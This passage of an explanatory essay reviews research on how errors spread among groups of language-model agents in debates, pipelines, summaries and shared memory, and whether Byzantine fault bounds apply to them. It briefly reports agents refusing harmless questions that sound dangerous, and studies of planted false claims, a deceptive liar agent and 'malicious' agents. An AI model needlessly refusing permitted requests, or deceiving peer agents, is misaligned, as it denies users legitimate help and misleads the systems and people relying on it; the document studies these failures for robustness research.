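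Teams of different models are more likely to overturn a wrong majority. In the same study, mixed teams overturned 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of identical models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found that mixing models improved every debate method they tried. Without mixing, none of their five methods significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in more than 20 per cent of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

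Chen and colleagues estimated how much different models could gain from each other when looking for errors. A judge that always sided with whichever of two models was right would make 18 to 77 per cent fewer mistakes than the better model alone. To capture some of this gain, they told the debaters to add missing evidence and point out weaknesses in their own claims, instead of trying to win or agree. A program checked that quotations were exact, and a judge read the whole debate, including the remaining disagreements. On average across six pairs of models, this was the only debate format that beat the stronger model in each pair, and it also beat repeated sampling from one model with the same token budget.

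The choice of model also matters. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate among Qwen3-4B agents continued to outperform a vote across rounds, while agents using the slightly smaller and older Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing from debate. Both models are very small, and the difference in their results is a reason not to assume that the neutral results for models from 2024 apply to current frontier models.

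### Updates that favour right answers

If debate is neutral because right and wrong answers carry equal weight, giving right answers more weight should improve it. Choi and colleagues first tested an ideal version in which an agent that gave the right answer had to keep it for the rest of the debate. In five-round debates among Qwen2.5-7B agents, average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent, compared with 76.9 per cent for the vote. The experimenter must know the right answer to apply this rule, so the result only shows how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a right answer.

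They then tested two practical rules that use the majority answer as a substitute for the truth. Under the first, an agent that agreed with the majority in the previous round keeps its answer. This raised average accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Under the second, each agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30 per cent and otherwise answers again. This raised average accuracy to 75.8 per cent. Both rules make debate less harmful, but neither beat the vote on average with any number of rounds tested. Both are unlikely to reduce shared errors because they also reinforce the majority when it is wrong.

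### Varied starts and honest confidence

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, propose two changes that do not rely on the majority. The first is to sample ten answers from a model, rather than five, and start the debate with five that include as many different answers as possible. The proportion of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer rose from 79.2 to 91.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2 to 90.3 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B.

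In the second change, each agent states its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the models to give high confidence to right answers and low confidence to wrong ones, and to take their peers' confidence into account. They prove that if more confident answers are more likely to be right, and agents weight answers by confidence, belief in the right answer rises on average.

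In the counting example, suppose the agent with counts of 3 and 2 adds 0.8 to its counts for each right answer from a peer and 0.4 for each wrong one. Its expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to about 0.63. If the weights are swapped because peers are more confident in their wrong answers, it falls to about 0.57. Weighting answers by confidence therefore helps only if the models are well calibrated, and the small models that Hu and Qu misled were highly confident in their new wrong answers.

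The next table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on the six benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues used. For comparison, the "answer selection" row shows models that they trained to choose the best answer from the debate but did not reward for accurate confidence.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate, five agents and five rounds | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
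| Varied start | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied start and answer selection | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied start and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Both changes beat the vote on average, but much of their improvement over ordinary debate only makes up for ordinary debate having done worse than the vote. Compared with the vote, the varied start gained 0.7 points with Qwen and 1.1 with Llama, and trained confidence gained 1.3 and 2.5. The varied start also had ten initial answers to choose from, twice the number of debating agents, so a vote among all ten would be a fairer comparison.

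The evidence that variety itself helps is weak. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the number of different starting answers and the gain from debate was only 0.07 in Qwen and 0.02 in Llama. These correlations were statistically significant because the sample was very large, but variety explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in the gain. The proof that a varied start helps also assumes that debates starting with a larger number of different answers are at least as likely to succeed. This may not hold when most samples are right, because choosing different answers then brings extra wrong ones into the debate.

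The evidence for trained confidence is stronger because some of the gains appeared on benchmarks outside the training data. On GPQA, accuracy was 1.5 points above the vote for Qwen and 6.2 points above it for Llama. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the gains were 3.1 and 5.0 points. Part of the improvement may come from training the models rather than from the exchange of confidence, since the training also rewarded right answers. Zhu and colleagues tested only groups of identical agents and did not measure whether the agents' remaining errors were more or less likely to be shared.

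## How errors pass through pipelines, summaries and shared memory

Agents in a debate all answer the same question, so they can compare a wrong answer with others. In a pipeline, each agent does a different job using the previous agent's output. Suppose the agent that got the party problem wrong tells a booking agent that the two venues cost the same at eight guests. Mark expects nine, so the booking agent picks the venue with the flat fee, which will cost him 245 dollars with food instead of 225. A third agent then enters the booking in a budget. Neither later agent worked on the original problem, so they have no other answers to compare with the wrong one, and the budget may not even include the eight-guest figure that led to the wrong choice.

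The error has still spread, because the budget depends on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts such hidden reliance as adoption too, although a search for the original wording would miss it.

Handovers also tend to remove signs of uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that compares two dates without having settled which founder the question is about. The next agent receives a confident comparison with no indication that it needs checking. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports a similar problem in a system where one agent interviews a person, another extracts the information and a third answers questions about it. Each handover lost or distorted some information, and the answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence.

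### A model of adoption

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a single false claim with an equation borrowed from models of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim in round *t*. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_{j}\big(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\big)\Big]$$

where the product covers all the agents whose messages agent *i* reads. An agent that has adopted the claim keeps it with probability 1 − *δ*. An agent that has not adopted it gets one chance to do so from each adopting neighbour, and each neighbour succeeds with probability *β*.

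For five agents that all read each other, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at 0.025. The table shows the equation's predictions with these values if one agent starts with the claim.

| Round | First agent | Each of the other four | Average share of adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

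In round 1, the other agents can get the claim only from the first agent. By round 2, each of them also reads three neighbours that may have adopted it. The probability that none of the four neighbours passes it on is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³, or about 0.41, so an agent that has not yet adopted the claim does so with probability of about 0.59.

While adopters are few, their number grows if *βρ*(*A*) > *δ*, where *ρ*(*A*) is the spectral radius of the matrix recording who reads whom. For five agents that all read each other, *ρ*(*A*) is 4. The condition doesn't work for one-way pipelines, because it describes growth sustained by repeated rounds of messages, and an error needs to travel down a pipeline only once. If no message travels back, *ρ*(*A*) is zero, so the condition predicts no growth however easily agents pass the claim on. Yet in a one-way chain of five agents that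 Xie and colleagues tested, about 92 per cent of the agents ended up with the planted text.

Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials for each network, planting a random codeword and counting an agent as an adopter if it repeated the codeword exactly. The estimates therefore describe how readily agents repeat meaningless text. Agents have no reason to correct a codeword, since it is neither true nor false, which may be why *δ*, the rate at which agents drop the claim, was close to zero. The equation also fitted logs of deliberate attacks, but less closely.

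The model has no term for the right answer, so agents that reject a claim cannot persuade those that hold it. It also gives every neighbour that has adopted the claim a new chance to pass it on in each round, whereas most groups in the twelve-round debates by Batra and colleagues never changed an answer after the first turn. The table is better read as an illustration of how fast repeated exposure can spread a claim than as a forecast for a real system.

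### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also planted a meaningful false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested six software frameworks for building groups of agents, with three or four agents in each group. In LangChain and MetaGPT, agents pass their work along a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a coordinator hands out tasks and collects the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read one shared conversation.

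In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2 per cent of agents had. The groups included reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop the error. A reviewer at the end of a chain sees a design and code that are consistent with each other because both assume the notice is true.

In the two frameworks with a coordinator, adoption depended heavily on where the notice began. It reached 100 per cent in both when the notice began with the coordinator, but only 15.9 per cent in CrewAI and 9.7 per cent in LangGraph when it began with a worker. The workers communicate mainly through the coordinator, so a worker's error usually spreads only if the coordinator passes it on.

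We can learn little about spontaneous hallucinations from these results, because Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system instructions. Developers use such instructions to give an agent its role and the facts it should rely on, so the agent is right to trust them. The experiment therefore measures how an error spreads from an authoritative source, such as project notes that nobody has updated. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final output in five of the six frameworks.

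### Correcting a claim after others have used it

An error takes more work to correct once later steps depend on it. In the party pipeline, changing the eight to a ten on the first day fixes the problem, but once the venue is booked, someone also has to cancel it and redo the budget.

Xie and colleagues measured the harm from late correction by counting the rounds of contaminated output before a correction arrived. The average was 1.0 round when they intervened at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. But this count will rise with almost any delay, and it doesn't show whether agents resisted the later corrections or how much work it took to repair the result.

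To catch errors earlier, Xie and colleagues built a layer that checks every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record go through, while those that contradict it go back to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. For claims that the record doesn't settle, the layer has three modes. The fastest tags them as uncertain and forwards them, the middle one verifies those from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest verifies them all. Verification uses GPT-4o-mini and a knowledge base that the researchers built.

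Across three frameworks, the layer kept the false claim out of the final output in 89 per cent of runs in its fastest mode, 93 per cent in the middle mode and 94 per cent in the strictest. The strictest mode used almost three times as many tokens as the fastest for each usable result. These figures are averages over tests with injected messages, and some combinations did much worse. For example, the fastest mode in LangGraph stopped one type of disguised claim in only 58.3 per cent of runs. The averages also include plain claims, which rarely spread even without the layer. Xie and colleagues did not report testing the layer on the notice in the system instructions or on errors the agents made themselves. A knowledge base that lacks the relevant fact could not settle such cases.

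In two studies, finding false claims without blocking them made little or no difference. When Xie and colleagues turned off the part of the layer that blocks claims and returns them, only 3.1 per cent of runs ended without the false claim, about the same as with no layer. Becker and colleagues' verifier, which listed doubtful claims for the debaters but blocked none, didn't raise accuracy.

### Chains in which errors seem to fade

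Passing work along a chain could also remove errors, since each agent has a chance to correct the previous one. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, allow for both possibilities. They score each response from 0 to 1 by how poorly its claims agree with reference facts and with the judgement of a language model. If $h_i$ is the score of the *i*-th agent's response, their simplest equation is

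$$h_i = \alpha\,h_{i-1} + \mu H(p) + \eta_i$$

The first term is the part of the score carried over from the previous agent, the second is the part due to the prompt *p*, and the last is random variation. Inherited errors shrink at each step when *α* is between 0 and 1, and grow when it is above 1. Even when they shrink, the score may not fall to zero, because the prompt keeps producing new errors. Jamshidi and colleagues leave estimating such coefficients to future work, so the equation is still an untested description of the chains.

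One study ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the prompt and all earlier responses. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third, which looks like strong evidence that later agents remove errors.

The choice of models explains part of this fall. GPT-5.3's average score over the whole experiment matches the average for first agents to six decimal places, and Llama-3-70B's matches the average for third agents. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third, and Llama may score lower on this measure regardless of position. In a further comparison of all six orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, well below the 0.418 it averaged in first position, and chains that ended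 with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271. By this rough comparison, a little over half of the fall comes from the position in the chain and the rest from the model.

A lower score also didn't make the responses more accurate. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains, while a single agent in the same study reached 0.792. When Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next, they classed 35.2 per cent as corrected, 19.4 per cent as weakened, 21.3 per cent as errors that persisted and 7.3 per cent as errors that grew worse. Agents spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8 per cent that had been right. They also deleted 11.4 per cent of the claims, so some of the apparent improvement comes from agents saying less.

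The size of these effects is uncertain too. The paper gives two different scores, 0.333 and 0.352, for the same comparison method, a model that answers using retrieved documents. It also describes chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but reports no results for either.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which has the same lead author, reports that errors grew instead. Six agents read each other's output over five rounds. Without any defence, hallucinations increased by a factor of 1.34, and by 1.45 when a few agents had most of the connections. Repeated exchange might explain why errors grew in this network and shrank in the one-way chains, but the two studies also used different questions, so comparing them doesn't establish this.

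### What summaries lose

Long tasks often produce more text than a model can read at once, so agents pass on summaries. Few controlled tests follow a factual error through a series of summaries, while more research examines how a text changes as models retell it.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording, meaning and factual detail can accumulate when models repeatedly translate a text, and that the amount of distortion depends on the languages. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through 100 retellings. The place, the organisation and the central figures tended to survive, but hedges, quotations and qualifying language disappeared quickly, and a later agent can't restore a doubt that is missing from its input. When the researchers asked the model to present the final version to a human reader, the number of surviving details hardly changed, from 8.7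 to 8.8.

The amount of distortion also depends on the instructions. In an earlier experiment, 15 agents preserved a message well as they passed it down a line, but the researchers had told them to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated the experiment without that instruction and concluded that the instruction accounted for the high accuracy.

The most carefully controlled test, in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026), looks at knowledge that the agents had to work out for themselves. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. One is a machine with two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, and pressing a button at the wrong time can end the attempt. In one condition, a single agent made eight attempts and kept its full history. In the other, eight agents made one attempt each, and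 each passed on a note of at most 300 characters, written from the previous note and its own attempt.

All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight agents, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four attempts, and it had lost between 19 and 48 per cent of what a model gained from its history. The notes' length was not the main obstacle, because the designers could state each world's rules in 300 characters, and with such a note even the weakest model tested reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of attempts.

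Liu then changed one feature at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the loss disappeared, so changing agents did no harm in itself. When agents still received a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record, the stronger models recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the worlds where it had been greatest. In those worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47 per cent of the relevant facts, up from 24 per cent in the ordinary chain. Most of the loss therefore came from summarising earlier summaries.

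This happens because an agent can work out some rules only by comparing several attempts. An agent that has seen one attempt and a short note can only guess why the attempt ended, and it passes that guess on in the next note without the evidence that might correct it. Asking agents to record their evidence, revise the old note or list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. Longer notes helped because they included more of the raw observations.

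Liu's comparisons show how much knowledge a chain of summaries loses, but not how much more often agents adopt a false claim as a result. They do support the precaution of writing each summary from the original record rather than from the previous summary.

### Memory that agents write and reread

A summary usually goes to the next agent, but agents can retrieve a stored record many times. There are few controlled tests of factual errors in stored records, and the main ones either involve a single agent or start with a deliberate falsehood.

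Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied one agent that answers questions from a store of records and writes its conclusions back into it. Records are never removed, so true ones can only dilute false ones. When 90 per cent of the records were false at the start, most runs ended with the store either mostly true or almost entirely false. Only 3.6 per cent of 220 runs ended in between, compared with the 20.6 per cent expected if outcomes were evenly spread, so an average across runs would describe very few of them.

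The outcome depended on how the agent's probability of copying a falsehood rose with the number of false records it retrieved. A newer model wasn't necessarily safer, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's store became almost entirely false in all 20 runs. Those runs used an invented world, so the model had no prior knowledge to rely on. When every record about a real fact was false, models copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best.

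One plausible remedy, admitting only new records that were consistent with the store, made matters worse because most of the store was already false. It left the store 99.3 per cent false for every model. Marking where records came from helped only if the marks were related to whether the records were true. Adding verified records worked better early in a run than late. In all these tests, the agent retrieved records at random. Ranking them by similarity to the question instead changed the share of runs that ended almost entirely false by 50 percentage points.

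Memory can also influence later agents in ways that checking its text won't reveal. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that summaries of toxic conversations could pass a toxicity filter and still make later agents' replies more toxic. This finding concerns toxicity rather than factual errors.

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared a memory. One agent promoted an invented claim, such as that a non-existent product belonged to some category, and five honest agents judged whether it was true. The agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a small simulated web, where any agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it. The paper compares the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.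 The table gives the percentage of honest agents that accepted a claim when asked without any other information and after ten rounds, averaged over three communication patterns.

| Model | Asked alone | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0 | 68.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6 | 39.9 |
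| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2 | 35.1 |

The differences are large, but they don't measure how much error spreads between honest agents. An agent asked alone has seen none of the liar's messages or articles, so the comparison includes the liar's direct influence on all five. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing. A better control would give each honest agent the liar's material but no contact with the other honest agents.

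The claims are also about things that don't exist and that the background pages never mention, so an agent has nothing that directly contradicts the liar. Accepting a supported claim about an unfamiliar product may be reasonable. But this doesn't explain all of the result, because the four Qwen models still accepted 82.4 per cent of claims that the researchers had classed as impossible.

A second experiment comes closer to benign contagion. Yu and colleagues removed the liar after the fifth round but left its articles and the honest agents' notes in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of the false claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After the removal, the claim survived with no agent trying to deceive the others, although searches could still return the liar's articles. Yu and colleagues did not repeat this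 test with frontier models.

They also tried to correct the false belief, which tests late correction more directly than counting contaminated rounds. Without correction, 84.4 per cent of the Qwen3-8B agents accepted the claim at the end. Reminding the agents from the start to think independently lowered this only to 79.7 per cent. Refutations added to the simulated web after the liar had left lowered it to 57.1 per cent, and a correction sent directly to every agent lowered it to 27.8 per cent. The direct message may have worked better because it didn't have to compete with the false articles for a place in the search results.

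## Whether a fixed fault bound still holds

In the shared-memory experiment by Yu and colleagues, each group of six agents had only one liar, yet nearly all the honest Qwen3-32B agents came to accept a false claim. The rule that *n* must be greater than 3*f* allows for one faulty member in six, but the result doesn't contradict the rule because the agents did not run a consensus protocol. Whether such a protocol would have helped depends on what the rule guarantees.

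### Where the bound comes from

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, describe a protocol that keeps copies of a service, such as a file system, in agreement on several machines. Up to *f* of the *n* machines may be faulty and never reply, so the protocol has to be able to continue after *n* − *f* replies. But the silent machines may only be slow, in which case all *f* faulty ones could be among those that replied. That leaves *n* − 2*f* replies from non-faulty machines, and these must outnumber the *f* faulty ones:

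$$n - 2f > f, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq 3f + 1$$

The same condition prevents the group from making two conflicting decisions. A quorum is any *n* − *f* members, which is enough to settle a decision. Any two quorums share at least 2(*n* − *f*) − *n* = *n* − 2*f* members. If all the shared members were faulty, they could support "eight" in one quorum and "ten" in the other, and both answers would pass. When *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, at least one shared member is non-faulty and will not support both.

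With seven members and *f* = 2, a quorum has five members and any two quorums share at least three, so at least one shared member is not faulty. With only six members, a quorum has four, and two quorums may share just two members, both of which could be faulty.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) reached the same bound with a different argument. Suppose a commander has two lieutenants. One lieutenant receives the order to attack, but the other tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the commander or the other lieutenant must be a traitor, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. No procedure can therefore protect three generals against one traitor. The proof extends this result to larger groups by letting each of the three generals stand for a third of the group.

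Lamport and colleagues show that more than two thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only need approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other. If orders are signed so that nobody can forge or alter them, the problem has a solution for any number of traitors. The number of faulty members a group can tolerate therefore depends on what those members can do.

### What the guarantee covers

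The procedure by Lamport and colleagues ensures that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if he is loyal. Each general can use this procedure to send his opinion to the rest, so that all loyal generals have the same list of opinions and take the majority. They then reach the same decision, and if they all held the same opinion at the start, they decide on it.

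Neither condition requires the decision to be correct. Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't define "bad plan". They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable when good generals disagree about whether to attack or retreat. It doesn't work for the party problem, where the correct answer is ten, not eight, however the votes divide.

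The 1982 paper also covers false information from outside the group. If a faulty radar supplies a meaningless reading, the procedure ensures only that all processors use the same reading. Lamport and colleagues therefore recommend several separate radars. An outdated price list is the same kind of faulty input. Seven agents that receive it can follow a consensus protocol perfectly and still agree on the wrong number of guests, eight.

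With ordinary software, a result that machines agree on is usually correct, because non-faulty machines compute the same result. Castro and Liskov require every copy of the service to be deterministic and to start in the same state. A user's program accepts a result once *f* + 1 machines have returned it. At most *f* of those machines are faulty, so at least one ran the service properly, and its result is correct.

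A language-model agent can follow every instruction and still be wrong, and its answer to the same question can vary between samples. If at most two of seven agents disobey the protocol and three return the same answer, at least one of those three followed the protocol, but the answer may still be wrong.

### Whether a wrong answer is a fault

Castro and Liskov call a machine non-faulty if it follows the algorithm and nobody can forge its signature. An agent that reads the party problem, reasons badly and honestly reports eight fits this definition. If only breaking the protocol counts as a fault, the theorem applies unchanged to language-model agents, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If discussion moves all seven agents to eight before the protocol starts, it must return eight rather than ten, because it guarantees to return whatever value all non-faulty members propose.

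A designer who cares about right answers may prefer to count every wrong agent as faulty. Then, if at most two of seven agents are wrong, the other five outvote them, and any answer that three agents share must be right. But *f* has to cover every agent that is wrong when the group votes, including any that had the right answer before the discussion and changed it.

In a debate, an agent that is right can become wrong by reading another agent's message. The classical model has no equivalent of this conversion. Castro and Liskov allow for an adversary that coordinates the faulty machines and delays messages, but a faulty machine can't make a non-faulty one faulty by sending it a message, because the non-faulty machine handles every message by fixed rules.

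The theorem is still true, since it applies only when at most *f* members are faulty. The designer's mistake is to estimate *f* from how often agents are wrong alone and then let them talk before they vote.

### Seven agents and two faults

A group of seven shows how much difference this can make. Suppose each agent is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, independently of the others, and they vote without discussion. The probability that three or more are wrong, which is more than *f* = 2 covers, is

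$$1 - 0.9^7 - 7(0.1)(0.9^6) - 21(0.1^2)(0.9^5) \approx 0.026$$

Now suppose that one agent is wrong, the other six are right, and discussion converts each of the six independently with probability *c*. Two conversions bring the number of wrong agents to three. The probability of at least two is

$$1 - (1-c)^6 - 6c(1-c)^5$$

The table gives the results as percentages. Its last column shows how often four or more agents are wrong, which is enough for a wrong answer to win a simple vote if they give the same one.

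| Situation | Three or more wrong | Four or more wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion, each agent wrong 10% of the time | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| One agent wrong at first, *c* = 0.3 | 58.0 | 25.6 |
| One agent wrong at first, *c* = 0.05 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| One agent wrong at first, *c* = 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

A conversion chance of 0.3 is near the top of the range that Becker and colleagues measured for misinformed agents, while 0.03 and 0.05 are closer to the values for the most resistant models in Hussain and Nielbo's test. Both studies used different group sizes and tasks, so these numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts for a group of seven.

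The rows with discussion assume that exactly one agent starts out wrong, which happens on 37 per cent of questions if each agent independently errs 10 per cent of the time. If the right agents face the same chance of conversion whenever at least one agent starts out wrong, then over all questions three or more agents end up wrong 34 per cent of the time at *c* = 0.3 and 6.6 per cent at *c* = 0.05, compared with 2.6 per cent without discussion.

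The calculation leaves out corrections, which can be common. But correcting the agent that started the error isn't enough if it has already misled others. At *c* = 0.3, three or more of the six initially correct agents switch to the wrong answer in 25.6 per cent of cases, so the group exceeds the bound of *f* = 2 that often even if it always corrects the first agent.

Adding agents helps only if conversion is rare enough. If one agent starts out wrong, the share of wrong agents after discussion approaches *c* as the group grows, while the share that the bound tolerates stays just under a third. At *c* = 0.3 the improvement is slow, and a group of 31 agents with *f* = 10 still exceeds its bound 41 per cent of the time. If *c* is above one third, a larger group is more likely to exceed its bound. If a tenth of the agents are wrong at the start, the limit for *c* drops to about 0.26.

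It is also generous to assume that the agents are converted independently, since all six read the same message. At the other extreme, the message converts all of them or none, and the group exceeds its bound with probability *c*, however many members it has. That probability is lower than the 58 per cent for independent conversion when *c* is 0.3, but higher than the 1.2 per cent when *c* is 0.03. Real debates may be closer to this extreme, because three agents in the long debates by Batra and colleagues counted as little more than one independent voter.

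### Errors that need no conversation

Keeping the agents apart stops them from converting one another, but they can still make the same mistakes. Castro and Liskov assume that failures are independent, and they state that their method cannot mask a software error that occurs at every copy. Copies of a language model share this kind of error whenever a question exposes a gap in the model's knowledge.

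Hao and colleagues tested separate GPT-4o agents and found that they shared a wrong answer on at least 2.4 per cent of questions. Suppose that all the agents are wrong together on 2.4 per cent of questions, and that each is independently wrong on 10 per cent of the rest. The table shows the percentage of questions on which more than *f* agents are wrong.

| Agents | *f* | Independent errors only | With the shared error |
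|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 25 | 8 | 0.05 | 2.4 |

Adding agents nearly eliminates the independent errors, but the total never falls below 2.4 per cent. The designer can lower that minimum only by making the agents less alike. Castro and Liskov similarly advise that each machine run a different implementation of the service on a different operating system, with its own password and administrator, so that one bug or stolen password doesn't affect them all. For language-model agents, this means using different models and sources of information.

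### Treating wrong answers as crashes

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Six Sigma Agent* that language-model agents need less protection than the Byzantine bound provides. Their system splits business tasks, such as checking invoices, into small steps. Several agents (five by default) do each step separately, and the system groups answers with similar meanings. A model then picks the best answer from the largest group. Patel and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a crash because models don't try to defeat the vote and their errors tend to differ. By their reckoning, tolerating *f* wrong agents takes 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1.

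Crashes are easier to tolerate than arbitrary behaviour. Liskov's *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance* describes a 1980s protocol that survives up to *f* crashes and a later extension that survives arbitrary failures. If machines can only crash, every reply that arrives is correct. Two quorums then need just one member in common to pass on an earlier decision, so with *n* machines, *n* − 2*f* must be at least 1, which requires at least 2*f* + 1 machines.

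An agent that gives a plausible wrong answer still responds on time and has its vote counted, unlike a machine that crashes. If three of five machines crash, the service stops and somebody notices, but if three of five agents give the same wrong answer, the system returns that answer as its result.

Even so, 2*f* + 1 is the right number for this system, for a different reason. A single program collects all the answers, so no agent can tell different peers different things, and *f* + 1 right answers outvote *f* wrong ones. The agents doing a step also don't read each other's answers, so they can't convert one another. The weak point is the assumption that their errors are independent and seldom match.

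Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps with up to thirteen agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. This figure seems to be calculated rather than observed, since an appendix derives it from the formula for independent errors. For thirteen agents, that formula gives about 1.0 per million. They also report a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of models from different families. At that correlation, their formula for correlated errors allows about 0.08 × 0.05, or 4,000 errors per million. They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but solving the same formula correctly gives a limit of about 0.00005 for thirteen agents.

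The rule for calling in extra agents causes another problem. The system starts with five agents and adds more only if fewer than 60 per cent agree, so three matching wrong answers end the vote. With independent errors of 5 per cent, three or more of the five agents are wrong in about 1,160 of every million votes. If their answers match, the system never calls the remaining eight agents, which could have outvoted them, and passes the wrong answer to later steps as a verified fact.

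Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct a bias that all agents share. They saw it fail when a task was ambiguous or required specialist knowledge that no agent had. Their design is a sensible way to remove scattered errors, but the evidence doesn't support a rate of a few errors per million.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of language-model agents remained reliable even when six of seven members were malicious, whereas the classical bound allows two. They attribute the result to the agents' scepticism towards wrong messages.

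The "malicious" agents were GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the GPT-4o-mini used for the normal agent. The paper lists the same ordinary instructions for both, to be helpful and solve the problem step by step. The attack strategies it describes concern only where the weaker agents are placed in the network. Each test used ten questions, chosen because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones often don't.

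On GSM8K, a school arithmetic test, 63 to 71 per cent of the agents' initial answers were right, depending on the network. Even if the normal agent got all ten questions right, the malicious agents must have got at least 57 per cent of their initial answers right. On average, only 2.0 to 2.6 of the seven agents started out wrong, which is close to the number the classical bound allows. The groups then answered 70 to 90 per cent of the questions correctly.

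Zheng and colleagues compared language-model agents with "traditional" agents whose answers they supplied directly. Groups of traditional agents got every question right with two malicious members, but their accuracy collapsed when there were more than two or three. The comparison doesn't show that language models tolerate more faults, because the malicious language-model agents were often right, while the malicious traditional agents were always wrong.

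The second task is better evidence that agents can correct each other. It consisted of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers, and an agent was wrong if it refused to help. 4.6 to 5.4 of the seven agents started out wrong. When every agent could read all the others, the share of right answers rose from 27 to 74 per cent, and the group was right on eight of the ten questions. But when a weaker agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network and all messages passed through it, the group was right on only one question.

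Zheng and colleagues then added a rule based on confidence. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group returns the answer with the highest average confidence, even if few agents support it. In one version, the agents state their own confidence. In the other, a small classifier called a probe estimates confidence from the model's internal activity as the model writes its answer.

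With the probe, the group was right on all ten questions in every network, although only one of the seven agents started with the right answer. The correct minority did win, but the probe had learned from answers labelled as right or wrong, so it gave the group information about the truth that a simple vote lacks. On held-out questions, the probe correctly classified 84 to 85 per cent of arithmetic answers and 93 to 95 per cent of answers to the safety questions. The sample was also very small, and a method that works 80 per cent of the time could easily get all ten questions right.

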